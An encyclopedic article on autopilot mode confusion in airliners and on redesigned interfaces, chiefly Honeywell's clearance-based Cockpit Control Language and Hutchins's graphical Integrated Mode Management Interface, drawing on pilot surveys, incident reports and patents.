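# Cockpit Control Language and other redesigns of the autopilot interface around the pilot

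## How pilots instruct an autopilot, and how mode errors arise

Cockpit Control Language is an experimental interface from Honeywell, a maker of aircraft electronics, that lets airline pilots instruct the automation in the form of clearances. A clearance is an air traffic controller's instruction or permission to fly a given route, altitude, heading or speed. Since the 1990s, Honeywell, NASA, Boeing and several universities have designed interfaces that accept instructions in terms pilots already use or show more plainly what the automation is doing. All of these designs address a problem with airliner automation, which has many settings, called modes. One knob or button can have different effects in different modes, so the aircraft sometimes does things its crew did not expect.

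The autoflight system consists of an autopilot, which moves the control surfaces; an autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust; a flight director, which displays steering cues for a pilot flying by hand; and a flight management system (FMS), a computer that stores the route, calculates the flight path and speeds, and can guide the aircraft to follow them.

### Panel, keypad and annunciator

Pilots interact with the automation in three places. One is the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons below the windscreen. Pilots use the knobs to set targets (the altitude, speed, heading or rate of climb that the automation should reach or hold) and the buttons to choose modes. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) describes it as the tactical control panel, and it suits short-term instructions such as a new heading from an air traffic controller.

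Each pilot has a control display unit (CDU), a keypad with a small text screen, for entering longer-term instructions. The crew enters the route as a list of waypoints, with any altitude or speed restrictions attached, and the list is spread over many pages of text.

The flight mode annunciator (FMA) is a read-only strip of abbreviations on the main flight display. It lists the active modes and the armed modes, which engage once some condition is met. A pilot who presses a button on the panel has to check the FMA to see what the button did. The lights in the panel's switches show only that the pilot has made a selection, but pilots often read the panel as if it showed the active mode.

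This arrangement developed piecemeal. In *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, a report for NASA, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins traces it through successive aircraft. The Boeing 727 had round dials and a rudimentary autopilot that could hold an altitude the aircraft had already reached, keep a heading or follow a radio beam. Its altitude alerter was not connected to the autopilot, so the aircraft could not level itself off at a chosen altitude. The DC-10's autopilot could do this and also fly a chosen rate of climb or descent, and an autothrottle worked alongside it. The designers gathered the growing number of controls on a panel below the windscreen and added an annunciator to help pilots keep track of the modes.

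The keypad came from a different line of equipment. The MD-80 had a performance computer for saving fuel in climb, cruise and descent, with a limited keyboard and four lines of text. On the Boeing 757 and 767, it developed into the flight management computer, which added a navigation database, a moving map and two new functions. Lateral navigation (LNAV) follows the programmed route, and vertical navigation (VNAV) flies the calculated climb and descent. The 747-400 put the remaining main instruments on screens and tidied up the annunciator. Each step added capability, but the panel, the keypad and the annunciator stayed separate, each with its own vocabulary. Hutchins counts at least ten "languages" for flight path information in a modern cockpit, from the controller's speech to the behaviour of the aircraft.

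### What a mode is

Hutchins defines an autoflight mode as a link between a target, which is a speed or a path, and a control, which is pitch (nose up or down), roll (banking left or right) or thrust. Heading select, for instance, links a heading on the panel to roll. Vakil's MIT thesis, *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (1996), adds to this definition the conditions under which the automation will switch to another mode. These conditions matter because pilots do not command every mode change. Some changes happen when the aircraft reaches a target, as when a climb gives way to altitude hold. Others protect the aircraft from flying too fast or too slow, and these can happen without any action by the crew.

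Sideways navigation is comparatively simple, since only roll is involved. Up and down is harder because pitch and thrust both affect speed and both affect the path. An aircraft with its engines at a fixed climb setting will slow down if the nose rises and speed up if it drops, so pitch can control speed. In level flight pitch has to hold the altitude, which leaves thrust to control speed. Hutchins condenses this into a rule:

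- when pitch controls speed, the autothrottle controls thrust, holding a set level such as climb power or idle;
- when pitch controls path, the autothrottle controls speed.

Four of the 747-400's modes show the rule at work.

| Mode | Pitch controls | Autothrottle controls |
|---|---|---|
| Flight level change (FLCH), in a climb | Speed, set on the mode control panel | Thrust, at a climb setting |
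| VNAV speed (VNAV SPD), in a climb | Speed, calculated by the FMS | Thrust, at a climb setting |
| Vertical speed (V/S) | Rate of climb or descent, set on the panel | Speed |
| Altitude hold (ALT) | Altitude | Speed |

Automatic landings are the one exception. The pitch mode for the landing flare engages at about 50 feet and the autothrottle goes to idle at about 25 feet, so for the last few feet nothing is holding a speed and the aircraft slows down.

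Instrument-rated pilots know the underlying principle from flying by hand, but the cockpit does little to show it. The modes in the first two rows of the table move the aircraft in similar ways. However, Boeing's names group VNAV SPD with VNAV PTH, a mode in which pitch follows a path, because the flight management system supplies the target in both. Hutchins watched a first officer at the end of a VNAV descent press the panel's speed button five times before giving up and choosing another mode. The button did nothing because it engages an autothrottle speed mode, and VNAV already controls speed. Pilots can memorise the operations manual's list of modes in which the button is inactive, but Hutchins found nothing in the training that explained the list.

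The 747-400 has 7 roll modes, 9 pitch modes and 5 autothrottle modes. That allows 315 combinations, of which about 60 occur, partly because the pitch and thrust rule excludes many pairings. Sixty is still a lot to remember, and the 747-400 is not unusual. Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008) say the typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes.

### An unexpected level-off out of San Diego

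Hutchins trained as a pilot and spent more than 300 hours observing crews from the cockpit jumpseat. Several of those flights left San Diego on a published route called the Peble One departure. Early in the climb, aircraft on this route must pass one waypoint at or below 8,000 feet to stay out of airspace that military fighters use. Of five Boeing 757 crews he watched fly the route, three were surprised when the aircraft levelled off there.

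In one of his cases, the crew loaded a departure that included an 8,000-foot restriction into the flight management system (FMS). They were cleared to 14,000 feet but set 8,000 in the altitude window of the mode control panel "just to be safe". After takeoff they climbed in flight level change, a mode that climbs to the altitude in the window regardless of restrictions in the FMS. As they passed 4,000 feet, the controller cleared them to climb to 14,000 without restriction. They set 14,000 in the window and engaged VNAV. Engaging VNAV brought the stored restriction into force, because a VNAV climb stops at the altitude in the window or the restriction in the FMS, whichever comes first. The aircraft began to level off as it approached 8,000 feet.

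The captain worked it out quickly, went back to flight level change, deleted the restriction on the CDU and engaged VNAV again. A second crew, cleared to 9,000 feet, took much longer. Although they had discussed the restriction before departure, they were puzzled when the aircraft stopped climbing at 8,000. They had passed the waypoint by the time they started to remove the restriction.

It is worth going round the first cockpit to see what was on view after the new clearance:

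- The altitude window on the mode control panel read 14,000. It was the most conspicuous statement of where the climb would end, and it was wrong for the next few thousand feet.
- The CDU held the restriction as a line of text on the page listing the legs of the route. That page might not have been open, and Hutchins judges that the restriction was not obvious even when it was.
- Hutchins does not record what the annunciator read. Boeing's abbreviation for a climb of this kind, VNAV SPD, has no altitude in it, so a pilot could have read it correctly and still not known about 8,000 feet.
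- The map showed the route from above. Maps of this type can carry altitude figures beside the waypoints, but they draw no vertical path.

The altimeter and the rate-of-climb indicator did reveal the level-off, but only once it had begun.

In other situations, the window overrides the computer. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report that some 737-300 pilots programmed a descent correctly, then watched the aircraft fly past the point where it should have started down because they had not lowered the altitude in the window. A pilot has to know which device governs at that moment, and no single display showed this.

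### Error, confusion and surprise

Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares a cockpit mode to the setting on a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player but turns off the television, because the remote is still in television mode. This is a mode error, an action that would be right in the mode the user believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode.

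Hutchins describes a case that the NASA researcher Everett Palmer observed in a simulator. Some pilots find automatic level-offs abrupt, so they soften them by switching to vertical speed mode shortly beforehand and reducing the rate of climb. This normally works, but if the automation has already begun to capture the altitude, pressing the vertical speed button cancels the capture, and the aircraft climbs past the altitude where it was supposed to level off. In Palmer's case, the pilot pressed the button less than a second too late.

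Mode confusion is the state of mind that can lead to such an error, a mistaken or uncertain belief about which mode is active or what it will do. An automation surprise is an event in which the automation works as designed but does something the crew did not expect. The Peble One crews had an automation surprise, and mode confusion seems the right description of its cause. The first crew had engaged VNAV themselves moments earlier, so they presumably knew which mode they were in, but they were wrong about where it would stop. That fits the definition of a mode error only loosely, although setting 14,000 in the window would have been enough in flight level change.

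The distinction matters for redesign because a more conspicuous mode name might have helped the pilot in Palmer's simulator, but would have done little for a crew that already knew the name. Sarter and Woods make a related point about automation that changes modes on its own. A mode error on a simple device requires someone to press something, whereas an airline pilot may make one by doing nothing, having missed a mode change and seen no reason to step in. Most of these episodes end harmlessly, but the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) took a fatal crash as its starting point, one to which conflicting actions by the crew and autopilot had contributed.

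### How common the problem was

The best-known early figures come from Wiener's three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines, *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989). *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) reports that, of almost 300 pilots who responded, about 55% agreed that things still happened in the 757's automation that surprised them, and about 30% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods, who reprint Wiener's charts, give the second percentage as about 20%. The difference may be because Wiener collected responses in both 1986 and 1987. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft.

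Sarter and Woods put the two statements to pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline. This time 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% that there were modes and features they did not understand. Feary and colleagues give the second figure as 40% and say the survey was of Airbus A320 pilots, but the original paper concerns the 737-300. Only 135 of 887 pilots replied, and those with problems to report were probably more likely to reply. Among pilots new to computerised cockpits, 72% reported surprises, compared with 42% of those who had flown in one before, though there were only 19 pilots in the second group.

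In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward repeated part of Wiener's survey a decade later with 757 and 767 pilots at another airline, and received 562 usable replies from 2,909 forms. The answers were similar, though slightly more favourable to the automation. On average, pilots still agreed that the automation surprised them and disagreed that it had modes they did not understand, though opinion about the modes was sharply divided. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported both problems less.

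All of these are attitude surveys. A pilot might agree that the automation "still" surprises them whether it happens weekly or once a year, and whether or not it matters. Studies that tested pilots are more informative, and their results are not reassuring. Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated trip that included an aborted takeoff, and 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was still controlling thrust. Four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those was just following the procedure. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 86% for the easiest event to 19% for the hardest.

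Incident reports offer another kind of evidence. Vakil and colleagues at MIT searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential US scheme to which pilots submit accounts of their own mishaps, for the years 1990 to 1994. Keywords such as "mode", "capture" and "annunciator" brought up 300 reports, and the researchers classed 184 of them as problems of mode awareness. Some 62.7% involved the vertical path or speed. Feary and colleagues give the breakdown by cause, in which a report could count more than once:

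| Perceived cause | Share of the 184 reports |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in entering data through the CDU | 46% |
| A failure, such as a database discrepancy or a hardware fault | 34% |
| Failure to detect or anticipate a mode change | 20% |
| Insufficient knowledge of the automation | 18% |
| Poor coordination between the pilots | 14% |

Later work often cites the number 184, but it is a weak measure of how often these events occur. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported or how many flights passed without one. Vakil points out that the vertical share may be inflated, because controllers' radar tracks altitude very precisely and the scheme offers pilots some amnesty, so a pilot who strays from an altitude has a particular reason to file a report. A third of the reports described something broken or inconsistent, which does not fit the strict definition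 of an automation surprise. The breakdown by cause is more useful. Typing mistakes outnumber missed mode changes by more than two to one, so a better annunciator could address only part of what these crews reported.

According to Hutchins, United considered VNAV too complex to teach, so it left pilots to learn it on the job rather than covering it at its training centre. Southwest fitted metal covers over the VNAV and LNAV buttons of its 737s so that crews could not use them.

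### Two gulfs

Feary and colleagues divide these difficulties into two kinds, using terms that Hutchins and others introduced in 1986. The gulf of execution is the mismatch between what pilots intend and how the interface lets them express it. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of finding out what state the automation is in.

Pilot intent, in this sense, is what the pilot wants the aircraft to do, stated as a manoeuvre or a clearance rather than a mode. "Climb to 14,000 feet, unrestricted" is a complete intention. To carry it out in VNAV, the Peble One crew had to enter a new altitude on the panel and make a deletion on the keypad, and the controller's words included no reminder to make the deletion. Sarter and Woods saw a simpler case of this problem in their simulator. Some pilots entered new targets, which would have been enough for a human colleague, but never activated a mode to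 pursue them and were surprised when nothing happened.

The annunciator is supposed to help pilots evaluate what the autopilot is doing, but they do not use it as its designers intended. The Boeing researchers in AeroSafety World reported that 30 to 40% of changes on it go undetected, even though a green box appears around each new entry. Several pilots in the survey by Hutchins and colleagues admitted that they did not always consult it, adding in the margin that they knew they should. Carelessness is one explanation. Another, from Hutchins, is that pilots who are unsure what the abbreviations imply for the flight have little motive to read them.

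Some redesigns change the input, so that a pilot can enter an instruction closer to the clearance as the controller spoke it. Others change only the display, and a few, including the one Hutchins built from his jumpseat observations, change both. Either approach could have helped the crew climbing out of San Diego. An input that accepted "unrestricted" as part of the instruction could have removed the 8,000-foot limit when the crew set the new altitude. A display that drew the coming level-off would have given them several thousand feet of climb in which to notice it.

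## Instructions in the form of clearances: Honeywell's Cockpit Control Language

Victor Riley, a senior scientist at the Honeywell Technology Center in Minneapolis, led a group that tried to narrow the gulf of execution by making the autoflight system accept instructions in the form of air traffic control clearances. Controllers issue clearances in a small and fairly rigid vocabulary, and airline pilots hear them and read them back on every flight.

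### From a call for revolution to a working platform

Riley (1996), in *What avionics engineers should know about pilots and automation*, partly blamed automation problems on engineers who automated whatever the technology allowed, with too little regard for what operators needed. The same year, Learmount reported in Flight International Riley's call for "revolutionary, rather than evolutionary" change. Riley likened the flight management system (FMS) to an early personal computer running DOS and wanted an equivalent of the Macintosh. Riley uses "intuitive" to mean natural because of something people have learned elsewhere. The Macintosh's waste bin makes sense to anyone who has used a real one. By that standard, clearances are a good foundation for a cockpit interface, because pilots already know them. Riley's group nevertheless went on to build a command language, which is closer in form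 to DOS than to a screen of icons.

Boeing, by contrast, had just designed the 777 with a cockpit similar to those of its earlier airliners, so that pilots could convert to the new aircraft with little training.

Honeywell filed the core patent, *Method and apparatus for avionics management*, in October 1996 and received it in December 1998. The company also demonstrated the idea to aircraft manufacturers while it was, as Honeywell told Norris of Flight International, "just a concept, not even a prototype". *A pilot-centered autoflight system concept* (Riley, DeMers and colleagues, 1998), a conference paper, presented it as one interface for both the autopilot and the FMS. The name was in print by the following year, when *The cockpit control language* (Riley, DeMers and colleagues, 1999) described the interface in a European aerospace journal.

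In *The Cockpit Control Language Program*, Riley, DeMers and colleagues (2002) later reported that they had spent three years turning a non-functioning mock-up into a working development platform. The platform included a program that interpreted a restricted form of English, a graphical interface and a redesigned control display unit (CDU). A short notice in Aviation Week, *Honeywell Technology Center*, singled out Riley and colleagues for their "plain English" language.

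Honeywell probably paid for the work itself. Its employees wrote the papers, and the abstracts mention no outside sponsor. The patents also lack the acknowledgement of federal funding that US law requires when a government contract has contributed to an invention.

### One vocabulary for the panel and the keypad

Riley (2000), in *Developing a Pilot-Centered Autoflight Interface*, distinguishes functional complexity from conceptual complexity. Roughly, the first is how much a system can do and the second is how much its user has to understand. Riley claims that the new design does more than a conventional FMS and is still far easier to learn, because pilots already have the concepts it uses.

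Riley makes a related distinction between the interface and the interaction. Shackleton and Misiak (2005) explain it in *Method and Apparatus for a Hierarchical Object Model-Based Constrained Language Interpreter-Parser*, a Honeywell patent application, using the example of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped circuit that aircraft fly while they wait. The interface is the physical screens and keys, and the interaction logic is the rules for getting something done with them. A pilot who has not recently built a holding pattern around an unpublished waypoint can spend several minutes finding the right steps by trial and error, and putting the same steps behind menus and icons would not help much.

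The avionics management patent sorts the language's words into three groups:

- **Actions** are verbs and prepositions, such as FOLLOW, AVOID, TO, AT, ABOVE and UNTIL. There are 29, and the inventors took them from the US handbook of controllers' phraseology.
- **Targets** are what the aircraft should reach, hold or follow, such as ALTITUDE, HEADING, WAYPOINT and RUNWAY. There are about 70.
- **Parameters** are mostly units and directions, such as FEET, KNOTS, MILES and RIGHT. There are 30.

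To go to 25,000 feet, the pilot selects TO, then 25,000, then FEET, reads the sentence on a display and presses GO. The sentence doesn't name a mode. The vocabulary goes beyond a controller's to include THRUST REDUCTION ALTITUDE and DISCONTINUITY, the FMS's term for a gap in the stored route.

The first version of the panel kept the usual knobs for speed, heading, altitude and vertical speed, and added sixteen action buttons. A display in the panel showed the current targets in its top row, with the last command and the one being built beneath them. Pilots could also build the same command sentences from menus on the navigation display or with a keyboard. In a conventional cockpit, pilots use the panel for an immediate climb and the CDU for an altitude restriction fifty miles ahead. In Cockpit Control Language, they give both instructions as sentences, and the one for the restriction includes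 the place where it applies.

The later CDU went further by replacing the traditional function keys with action keys such as AT, CROSS and HOLD, according to Riley's 2005 article for Aviation Today. The pilot uses the keys beside the screen to select from a list of possible next words.

A parser produces that list by breaking a sentence into parts and checking them against a grammar. To write the grammar, the developers collected common clearances, identified the verbs and targets in them, and had a program generate the permissible word orders. The grammar covers some 200 types of command and treats "when at" and "on reaching" as equivalent to "at". Pilots can enter the parts of a clearance in almost any order, although the parser has to distinguish CLIMB AT 20NM from AT 20NM CLIMB.

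Shackleton and Misiak follow the instruction "Cross MCW at or above FL210" through the parser. MCW is a waypoint, and FL210 is flight level 210, or roughly 21,000 feet.

1. The pilot types C. The parser can list the permitted words that begin with C, and the pilot chooses CROSS.
2. The pilot types MCW. It is not a word in the vocabulary, so the parser searches the navigation database and finds the waypoint there.
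3. The pilot types FL210. The parser cannot yet attach this to the command, because the pilot has not stated how the altitude applies. It offers a list that includes "above", "at", "at and maintain" and "at or above".
4. The pilot chooses "at or above" and enters GO.
5. The parser classifies the sentence as a crossing restriction, finds the equivalent FMS command in a table and sends it as a change to the flight plan.

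The last step shows that the language was a layer on top of an existing FMS. It gave pilots a new way to instruct the computer, which stayed largely the same.

### Two clearances through both interfaces

The core patent compares the language with a conventional system for a clearance to hold 25 miles southwest of the waypoint SRP, with right turns and two-minute legs. It takes the conventional sequence from an operating manual for business and commuter aircraft, so the steps on an airliner's CDU would differ in detail.

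| Part of the clearance | Conventional FMS | Cockpit Control Language |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles southwest of SRP | 7 steps: open the list of waypoints, invent a name (DAISY), define it as SRP/250/25, select it | 4 steps: 25MI, SW, FROM, SRP |
| Go there and hold | 5 steps: choose a direct route, then a pattern, then a holding pattern | 3 steps: TO, HOLD, AT |
| Right turns | 4 steps: specify the entry quadrant, then the inbound course and turn direction as 077/RTRN | 2 steps: WITH, RIGHT TURN |
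| Two-minute legs | 2 steps: 2.0, LEGTIME | 4 steps: AND, 2, MIN, LEGS |
| Carry it out | 1 step: ACTIVATE | 1 step: GO |
| Total | 19 | 14 |

The saving of five steps is modest, but the difference in what the pilot has to know is larger. With the conventional system, the pilot has to know that an unpublished point needs a name, that it is defined as place/bearing/distance, and which page comes next. The pilot also has to convert "southwest" into a bearing. The patent's conversion appears to be wrong, since it uses 250 degrees instead of 225, which would put the point about 11 miles from the intended one.

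However, only the conventional sequence includes an inbound course, the line along which the aircraft returns to the holding point on each circuit. A holding pattern needs one, so the computer would have to assume it when given the sentence. A pilot may well want that, but the sentence is simpler partly because it leaves this decision to the computer.

By 2000 the sentences had become shorter. Shackleton and Misiak cite an example from Riley's paper in which the controller says "Hold at twenty miles before Alamosa" and the pilot enters HOLD 20 BEFORE ALS. The parser fills in the words the pilot leaves out.

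A descent is a harder test, because it involves speed and altitude together. Riley's article for Aviation Today gives the clearance "Cross Farmington above FL230", for which the pilot presses CROSS, types FMN and chooses ABOVE from the options. Suppose, as an illustration, that the controller instead wants the aircraft to cross Farmington at FL230 and 280 knots. On a typical Boeing the crew would do something like this:

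1. Open the CDU page that lists the legs of the route and find FMN.
2. Type 280/FL230, with the speed first, and press the key beside the waypoint.
3. Check the revised route and press the execute key.
4. Lower the altitude in the window of the mode control panel, without which the aircraft will stay at its cruising altitude.
5. Check on the flight mode annunciator that vertical navigation (VNAV) is engaged.

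With the Cockpit Control Language, the pilot would presumably enter CROSS FMN AT FL230 AND AT 280 KNOTS, followed by GO. This string is also an illustration, since the published examples combine a waypoint with an altitude but do not add a speed. The pilot would no longer have to think about the page, the slash or the order of the numbers. Step 4 may still be necessary, because Honeywell's published descriptions do not explain whether a crossing restriction would be enough to start the descent or whether the pilot would also have to enter a new cleared altitude. If a new altitude were needed, pilots could make the same mistake as the 737-300 crews who programmed a descent and then flew past its starting point.

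### Fifteen minutes, against weeks

Accounts differed on how quickly pilots could learn the interface. Honeywell told Norris that they could learn the basic functions in about 10 minutes. Riley and colleagues wrote in their 1998 conference paper that "most pilots" could learn to use it within about 15 minutes. In the 2000 paper, the claim was that "any pilot" could do so in 10 to 15 minutes. The time given for learning a conventional system also changed, from "weeks" in the earlier papers to "hundreds of hours" in the 2005 article.

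The earliest figures also predate a working system. According to the 2002 paper, the mock-up became functioning software over the preceding three years, so pilots who learned the interface in 1998 were presumably learning to compose sentences on a mock-up that could not yet interpret them.

"The basics" included tasks that are not easy on a conventional CDU. According to Shackleton and Misiak, users learned within the fifteen minutes, with minimal help, to enter a required time of arrival at a waypoint and a holding pattern around an unpublished waypoint. Riley's later account is a little more cautious, giving about 15 minutes for learning to use the system and "less than an hour" for entering complex commands such as holds and airway intercepts. None of the available accounts gives the number of pilots in these sessions, their experience or how often they made mistakes.

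Riley describes one comparison in more detail in Aviation Today. Ten pilots planned a route and then changed it in response to a series of clearances, using both the Cockpit Control Language and a modern graphical flight planning tool. They took about half as long with the language. All ten found the graphical tool frustrating and had trouble remembering its procedures, and one never finished the scenarios with it. The language also had a graphical interface, but the pilots hardly used it because the keypad was faster.

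This is decent evidence for Riley's distinction between interface and interaction. If graphics were what mattered, the graphical tool should have done better, and the pilots should have preferred the graphical half of Honeywell's own system. But the trial was small, and the team that designed the winning interface ran it. Riley does not identify the competing tool or say whether half the pilots used it first. Most importantly, the trial did not compare Honeywell's interface with a conventional CDU, so it does not test the contrast between minutes and weeks.

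That contrast is probably unfair. Weeks of FMS training cover much more than entering clearances, including performance calculations, failures and airline procedures, and a pilot converting to an aircraft with the new language would still need most of it. The language is more likely to help pilots retain their skills. Shackleton and Misiak argue that once route changes arrive mainly by data link, as text messages that the FMS can load, pilots will get out of practice at entering them through a conventional CDU. These messages follow the same logic as the Cockpit Control Language, so using them should keep pilots proficient at entering its commands by hand. Testing pilots some months after training could have checked this, but Honeywell does not appear to have published such a test.

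Riley reports how quickly the ten pilots finished but not how many of their entries were wrong. Error counts would have been more useful, because data entry mistakes were the most common cause in the incident reports that Vakil and colleagues collected, and a better input language ought to help most with those.

### Whether mode errors become impossible

Honeywell's boldest claim, as Norris reported it, was that mode errors could not happen because the new functions did not rely on modes. The claim has some merit, because a pilot cannot easily press the right button in the wrong mode if each button has a single meaning and each command is a complete sentence.

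Riley's article in Aviation Today describes a good test case, the MD-80's version of the trap that Palmer observed in a simulator. Pilots who adjusted the rate of climb to level off more gently accidentally erased the altitude they were climbing to. In a language of clearances, the rate of climb and the final altitude are separate statements, so changing one doesn't have to cancel the other.

In a clearance, however, TO 25,000 FEET specifies where the climb ends but not whether pitch or thrust controls speed on the way up. Since the pilot has not chosen a mode, the computer must. The parser converted sentences into ordinary FMS commands, so the system very likely still used modes underneath. Honeywell's published accounts do not include the rule for choosing between them.

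This would usually not matter to the crew, but it would when the engines could not deliver both the speed and the rate of climb. If pitch controls speed, the aircraft keeps its speed and climbs more slowly, whereas if pitch holds a rate of climb, it keeps climbing and loses speed, which is much more dangerous. The same sentence could lead to either result. Honeywell's first panel kept buttons for vertical speed and flight path angle, and a pilot who used them would need to understand the pitch and thrust rule as much as before.

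The designers did plan for some kinds of faulty instruction. When words are missing, the parser inserts them if there is only one possibility and otherwise presents a list, as it did with MCW and FL210. If the grammar is wrong, the pilot gets a warning. But the pilot has to notice when a correctly formed instruction names the wrong place. Honeywell's example was a crew in Mexico who enter a waypoint in Alaska and see the mistake on the navigation display. A waypoint with a similar name thirty miles off the route would be much harder to notice.

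A naturally phrased command can still mean something its writer did not intend. *Method and apparatus for aircraft systems management*, a patent that Honeywell filed in 1999, extends the idea to cabin temperature, lighting, fuel pumps and other equipment. Its sample commands include "cabin lights off below 1000 feet". The inventors were presumably thinking of the approach to landing, but taken literally, the command would also turn off the cabin lights at the gate of any airport near sea level.

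The largest gap in Honeywell's language concerns conflicts with the stored route. The Peble One crew would have entered their new clearance as TO 14,000 FEET. If the computer had treated this as replacing everything stored below 14,000 feet, the crew would not have been surprised, but the computer would also have removed restrictions that a controller expected them to observe. If it had kept the stored restriction, the aircraft would have levelled off at 8,000 feet as before. The patent's word lists, which the inventors believed to be nearly complete, do not include "unrestricted". They do include CLEAR and CONSTRAINT, which a pilot could perhaps have used to delete the restriction, but only after remembering that it was there.

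The parser in the 1999 patent rejects values outside fixed limits, such as a cabin temperature of 8 degrees. Such limits cannot catch every instruction that the aircraft is unable to carry out, because what it can do in flight depends on its weight, the wind and the distance remaining. Shackleton and Misiak discuss a controller who sends a text clearance for an altitude that the aircraft is too heavy to reach. The pilot copies the message into the command field, changes the altitude to a feasible one and returns it as a request. Once the controller agrees, the pilot can execute the same sentence. This is a neat use of a shared language, but someone has to realise that the original altitude is out of reach. For a descent too steep to fly, the crew would presumably have seen whatever warning the underlying FMS provided.

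The vocabulary also kept some settings that behave like modes. The panel in the avionics management patent has AUTO buttons that take the speed, heading or altitude from the flight plan, and a PLAN button that does this for heading and altitude together, so a crew can still be wrong about whether the aircraft is following the knob or the plan. Conditional sentences raise a similar problem. "Landing Gear Down Below 300 Feet", another of Honeywell's samples, has no effect until the aircraft descends through that height, so it is much like an armed mode. The panel's display had room for only the last command and the next one, so a pilot who had entered several others since might have forgotten the conditional command.

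So Honeywell's claim holds for one class of error, in which a control does something different because of a mode the pilot has overlooked. Pilots might still not know what the aircraft was about to do. Riley later put "modeless" in quotation marks and claimed only that such an interface could improve usability more than a graphical version of the conventional FMS would. Honeywell does not appear to have published any trial comparing how many errors, mode errors or otherwise, pilots made with the language and with a conventional cockpit.

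### What became of it

In 2005 Riley, who was by then running a human factors consultancy, wrote that the concept was still in development at Honeywell's laboratories in Minneapolis. No later published account of the programme is known, nor any announcement that Honeywell had cancelled it. It is not clear whether any of the manufacturers that saw the early demonstrations asked for more.

Honeywell's products moved towards graphics. AIN's *future fms* (2009) describes iNav, Honeywell's planning interface in Dassault and Gulfstream business jets, in which pilots drag the route line on a map. Clicking on a waypoint brings up a menu of instructions a controller is likely to give, including "go direct", "hold" and "intercept". These menus resemble the lists of next words in Riley's CDU, though AIN does not connect the two. Honeywell also kept working on clearances. *System and method for assisting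 flight crew with the execution of clearance* (Baladhandapani, Judd and colleagues, 2022), a Honeywell patent application, proposes software that breaks a controller's message into separate tasks for the crew. The clearance still has to be converted into cockpit procedures, but the software helps the pilots do this.

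## A graphical mode panel: Hutchins's Integrated Mode Management Interface

In the early 1990s, Edwin Hutchins and a small team at the University of California, San Diego, developed the Integrated Mode Management Interface (IMMI) under a NASA grant. Unlike Honeywell, which wanted to spare pilots from thinking about modes, Hutchins kept the modes and tried to show what each one would do. The IMMI was a touchscreen that replaced the mode control panel and took over much of the annunciator's function, so a pilot could use one display to choose a mode, check it and see where it would take the aircraft. The control display unit (CDU) stayed because the IMMI did not handle route entry.

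### Fieldwork in the cockpit

Hutchins borrowed methods from cognitive anthropology, which studies how the members of a community organise what they know. The main one is participant observation, in which the researcher joins in until able to talk and act roughly as the members do. Over seven years Hutchins earned a commercial pilot's licence with instrument and multi-engine ratings, attended the ground schools for the Boeing 747-400 and the Airbus A320, and interviewed pilots dozens of times. The ground schools made the 300 hours in the jumpseat more useful, because Hutchins could then see what pilots had decided against as well as what they were doing.

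The count of ten "languages" for the flight path came out of this work. They are:

1. the controller's speech
2. the shorthand in which pilots write down a clearance
3. the positions of the flight controls and thrust levers
4. selections on the mode control panel
5. the abbreviations on the flight mode annunciator (FMA)
6. the main flight display
7. the text on the CDU
8. the map
9. printed charts
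10. the behaviour of the aircraft itself

On a typical approach the crew translates among all of these, except perhaps the written shorthand. Some pilots thought the list too short, because the CDU, the map and the charts each contain several languages of their own. Hutchins objected that nobody had chosen these ten languages, and thought that a few could do the same job. Hutchins did not object to variety itself. Planning a route around bad weather, for example, is much easier on a chart than from a printed description of the fronts, so plotting them can be worth the trouble.

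One flight shows how the translation can go wrong. A controller had turned a departing aircraft off its route and then cleared it to rejoin. The captain changed the route on the CDU and executed the change, which felt like the end of the task, but did not arm lateral navigation by pressing its button on the panel. The aircraft crossed the route and flew about two miles past it. The captain later complained that the automation had failed to capture the route.

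To find out what pilots need to know about modes, Hutchins used componential analysis, a technique that anthropologists had applied to words for relatives. It looks for the smallest set of distinctions that accounts for the differences in meaning within a group of words, as sex does for "aunt" and "uncle". Five distinctions turned out to separate all the vertical modes in both Boeing's and Airbus's naming schemes:

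- what pitch is controlling, such as a speed or a path
- what thrust is controlling: a speed, idle, or a limit such as climb power
- where the target comes from, for example the crew or the flight management system (FMS)
- whether the mode respects restrictions stored in the FMS
- whether the aircraft is level or changing altitude

A pilot operating the system also has to know whether the autopilot is on, which modes are engaged, armed or available, and which target takes priority when two conflict.

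A name like VNAV SPD conveys only two of these things. Hutchins reckoned that a graphical symbol could convey up to four at once.

Hutchins also asked pilots to compare mode names three at a time and judge how similar they were. When plotted with similar names close together, the modes spread out along two dimensions. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow* (1999), Hutchins interprets the dimensions as the source of the target and the choice between pitching to a speed and pitching to a path, but concedes that seeing them takes "a little imagination". These are also the two distinctions that Boeing's names convey best, so the pilots may have been sorting abbreviations, which would reveal less about how they think when flying.

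Pilots do not seem to learn the missing concepts through experience. The slide *After 18 months in service*, from one of Hutchins's lectures, reports that pilots had learned when to expect trouble from the automation but still had no clear and complete model of how it behaved.

### Letting pilots see the answer

The idea behind the IMMI goes back to *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1985), in which Hutchins, Hollan and Norman argued that an interface feels direct partly because there is little distance between what the user intends and what the machine offers. Hutchins developed this into a more specific rule for the cockpit, that distinctions that matter to a pilot's reasoning should be easy to see. Pilots can then replace slow, fallible reasoning with perception, which is fast and copes better with distraction.

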